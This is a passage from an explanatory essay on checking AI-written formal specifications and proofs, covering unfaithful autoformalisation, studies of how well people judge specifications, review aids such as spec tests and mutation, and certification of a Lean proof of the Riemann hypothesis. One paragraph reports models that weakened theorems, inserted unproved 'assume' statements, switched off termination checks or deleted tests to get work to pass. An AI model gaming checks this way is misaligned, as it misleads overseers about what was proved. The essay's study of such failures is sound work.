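Another kind of error makes a false claim provable. Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina, an AI that translates mathematics into Lean, the deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3<sup>x+2</sup> is 9 times 3<sup>x</sup>. Kimina's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, since 3<sup>1</sup> is 3 and 3<sup>2</sup> is 9. Lean can prove the resulting theorem because its condition is never met.

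According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained translator in that study made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made them most often. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI-written Verus specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

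Faria and colleagues report much better results for 110 short Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote preconditions and postconditions logically equivalent to the experts' for 106 of them (96%). Three of the other four had preconditions that were too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. The task was easier because each program already existed and came with an English description and tests that the specification had to pass.

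### How much people need to understand

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to remain in charge of specifications while AI writes the code and the proofs. They expect AI to help people check that a specification covers every property they want. They accept AI-written proofs mainly because checking a proof takes little computation and does not require trusting the system that wrote it.

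*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that people check the statement being proved and leave the proof to the verifier. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to audit, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n greater than 2. A reader has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, but none of the proof. Miranda acknowledges that people may still read the statement too superficially, and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

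This division of work saves effort only if the specification is much easier to understand than the code and proof it replaces. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) imagines an engineer reading a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. Hickey estimates that review would take less than a tenth of the attention it takes now, but has not yet measured this. Some specifications are far longer, such as those for the Kubernetes controller in VeruSAGE-Bench.

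A stronger guarantee can also make the theorem's statement longer. A theorem that covers the compiled program and its use of memory has to include a description of the processor and the operating system, and someone has to check that description too.

Even a short requirement can involve difficult choices. A formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials has to define access, describe every route into the computer, and settle whether a stolen password counts as valid. Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless consider this requirement "quite easy" to specify. Tolmach and Klaus list similar choices for a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, a team has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations cannot be interrupted. From experience writing specifications,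 Donaldson disagrees with an older claim that the mathematics of specification is easy.

Keles argues that formal verification is hard to verify because definitions, models and provers all need outside review. A bug report is much easier to assess than a proof because it concerns one case that a person can reproduce, while a proof covers every case. People came to trust CompCert and seL4 through extensive peer review and years of use, and they still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, so most of it can't get that kind of scrutiny. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved rather than call software formally verified. Keles also doubts that some software, such as a user interface, has any single definition of correctness.

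Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, consider what happens when people can no longer assess the answers of AI models. They argue that formal verification will not solve this problem, because many tasks are hard to formalise and specifications may be wrong. They add that if an AI's formal proof is too long to inspect, people have to trust the AI. Here they overlook the kernel, which can check such a proof, but their objection does apply to long definitions and specifications.

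Marro and colleagues propose asking people smaller questions. One AI looks for an error in another's work and submits evidence, such as a counterexample. A person then decides only whether the evidence is good. In their trial on mathematics questions, AI judges settled 576 such claims about answers and passed 44 to people.

The same method could work for specifications. Someone who reads the faulty sorting specification may not notice that it allows a program to always return an empty list, but anyone who sees the program `return []` can confirm this in seconds. A confirmed counterexample proves that the specification is wrong. If nobody submits one, the specification may be right, or the critics may have missed the problem.

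### How well people judge specifications

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the common belief that people can use formal specifications to check a system. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

The participants judged plans for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team's robots, which never moved. Each question showed a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it valid), no plan could meet it, or some plans that met it would lose.

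Everyone received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then answered 30 questions. The researchers paid $5 plus about 67 cents for each correct answer, with an extra $25 for the best score.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications in the study were valid.

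Participants gave mostly correct answers when a specification was valid, but mostly wrong ones when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer of the sorting specification could make the same mistake by confirming that merge sort meets it without checking which other programs also do.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), but the participants who had it were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot explain all of the errors.

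Siu and colleagues do not claim that reviewers of real systems would do as badly. The task was new to every participant, a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar, and they had no software to help them explore a specification. On the other hand, the specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than most real systems would need.

Earlier studies found similar weaknesses in people with training. Siu and colleagues describe experiments in which computer scientists who knew the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Students in another study recognised Z's symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

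Greenman and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related notation. They warn that a tool will apply a property even if the user who wrote it misunderstands it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the study's data and again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. They also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and found that none had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors.

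Faria and colleagues ran a small study of people working with AI. Seven master's students, each with six weeks' experience of Dafny, completed six tasks, such as finding the minimum of an array or sorting it. They had to add whatever Dafny needed to verify the program, including preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Each student used an AI assistant for three tasks and worked by hand on the other three, with 15 minutes for each.

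| | With the AI assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The 42 tasks divide into 21 with the assistant and 21 by hand. The higher rate corresponds to 18 of 21, but the lower rate, 42.1%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 21. It does match 8 of 19, so the researchers may have left out two tasks. With only seven students, the size of the difference matters more than the exact figures.

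The study measured how well students could produce specifications, but not whether they could spot a bad one. Every task came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so a student could accept the assistant's work without understanding it. Hickey has designed an experiment on how easily people can read specifications in two different logics, but has not yet run it.

### Aids to review

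People tend to approve what they read, so the most useful aids show them a specific case that the specification handles wrongly. A team can generate many of these cases automatically.

**Testing the specification on examples.** An ordinary test runs the program. Dafny can also check a test against the specification alone, without looking at the program's code:

```
method TestSort() {
  var b := Sort([3, 1, 3]);
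  assert b == [1, 3, 3];
}
```

If the specification requires only ascending order, it also allows `Sort` to return an empty list. Dafny therefore cannot prove the assertion, and the test fails even if the code inside `Sort` is a correct merge sort. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same multiset of elements as the input, the assertion follows, though Dafny may need a hint to prove it.

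Tests that should fail expose the opposite mistake. If a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] may return any match, Dafny should not be able to prove that the answer is position 0. If it can, the specification is too strong. Binary search works only on sorted lists, so a call with an unsorted list should fail. If it does not, the precondition is too weak.

Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts to annotate programs. In seven, the code met the specification but the tests revealed that the specification was too weak. Tests that should fail caught the four specifications that differed from the experts', and Claude then corrected all four. These were textbook programs with good tests. A test can reveal only a mistake that someone anticipated. If the same AI writes both the specification and the tests, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. Hickey suggests having a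 separate AI derive the tests from the original English request.

A tool can test a specification by adding a bug to the program and checking whether the specification rules it out. For example, it could make merge sort drop the last number before returning the list. If the specification requires only ascending order, the altered program still meets it, which shows the reviewer that the specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

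The results need interpretation because an alteration may be harmless. When merge sort combines two lists of whole numbers, replacing ≤ with < in the comparison does not change the output, so a good specification should still accept the program. An alteration can also break a proof just because the proof closely followed the old code. To show that the specification excludes the altered program, the tool needs an input on which the program violates the specification.

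**Checking that the preconditions can be met.** Hickey would require at least one input that satisfies the preconditions and for which the program's output satisfies the postconditions. This would expose the theorem about 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, since nobody could supply a suitable x. But one example does not show that the theorem covers enough inputs. A sorting specification limited to lists of one number would pass this check, as would the original lean-zip theorem with its size limit.

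An agent that cannot prove a theorem can sometimes make progress by weakening it, which is a reason to keep the specification out of the AI's reach. Faria and colleagues had to guard against models that added unproved `assume` statements, switched off the check that a program finishes, or deleted tests. If a person writes the theorem in a locked file, Comparator can detect any change to it. Hickey also proposes showing reviewers only the changes to public specifications and shared definitions, with proofs and internal lemmas hidden.

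Locking a specification file prevents later changes, whether the specification is good or bad. It also does not address mismatches between a model and the real code. For those, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules where possible, or running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

Siu and colleagues suggest three ways to improve how people review specifications, none of which they tested. Asking reviewers to choose the valid specification from several may produce less bias than asking them to approve or reject a single one, and showing example runs may make a specification's consequences easier to see. They also think that the training given to auditors and quality inspectors, who look for violations, may be a better model for training reviewers than a course in logic.

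### Certifying a proof that nobody can read

The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains 175,187 Lean files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, a reader needs to read only two of them to see what it claims. One defines four statements, and the other proves those statements and Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining files.

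The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds:

1. **The statement is right.** It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. **The files compile.** Dozens of people compiled them without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The files prove that statement.** The community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the release.
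4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

Only the first required people to judge what something meant. Sutherland supplied evidence for the others. Sutherland checked that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out altered definitions in those files, and confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

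The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The release also proves similar statements about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib did not already contain these statements, so readers had to examine them from scratch.

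Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes conditions one at a time and shows what each one excludes. For example, one statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so replacing < with ≤ at 0 would make the statement false.

A correct kernel gives some protection against that mistake because it rejects any proof of a false statement. However, it can still accept a proof of a true statement that is too weak. If the theorem covered only zeros with a real part between 0.4 and 0.6, every checker could accept its proof, and the rest of the hypothesis would remain open.

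This kind of mismatch occurs in practice. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code covered the conjecture.

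In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but considers this an appeal to authority. Friedman argues that mathematicians should still study a proof until they have convinced themselves. This objection applies less to software, where users mainly need the program to work, although engineers who later have to change it also need to understand it.

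The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case for reviewers. Mathematicians had studied it since 1859, and its formal statement was already in a public library of formal mathematics. A new program usually has a new specification, which few people have read and which may change every month.

Even expert review of a well-known result may fail. Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will, within a year, pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny.
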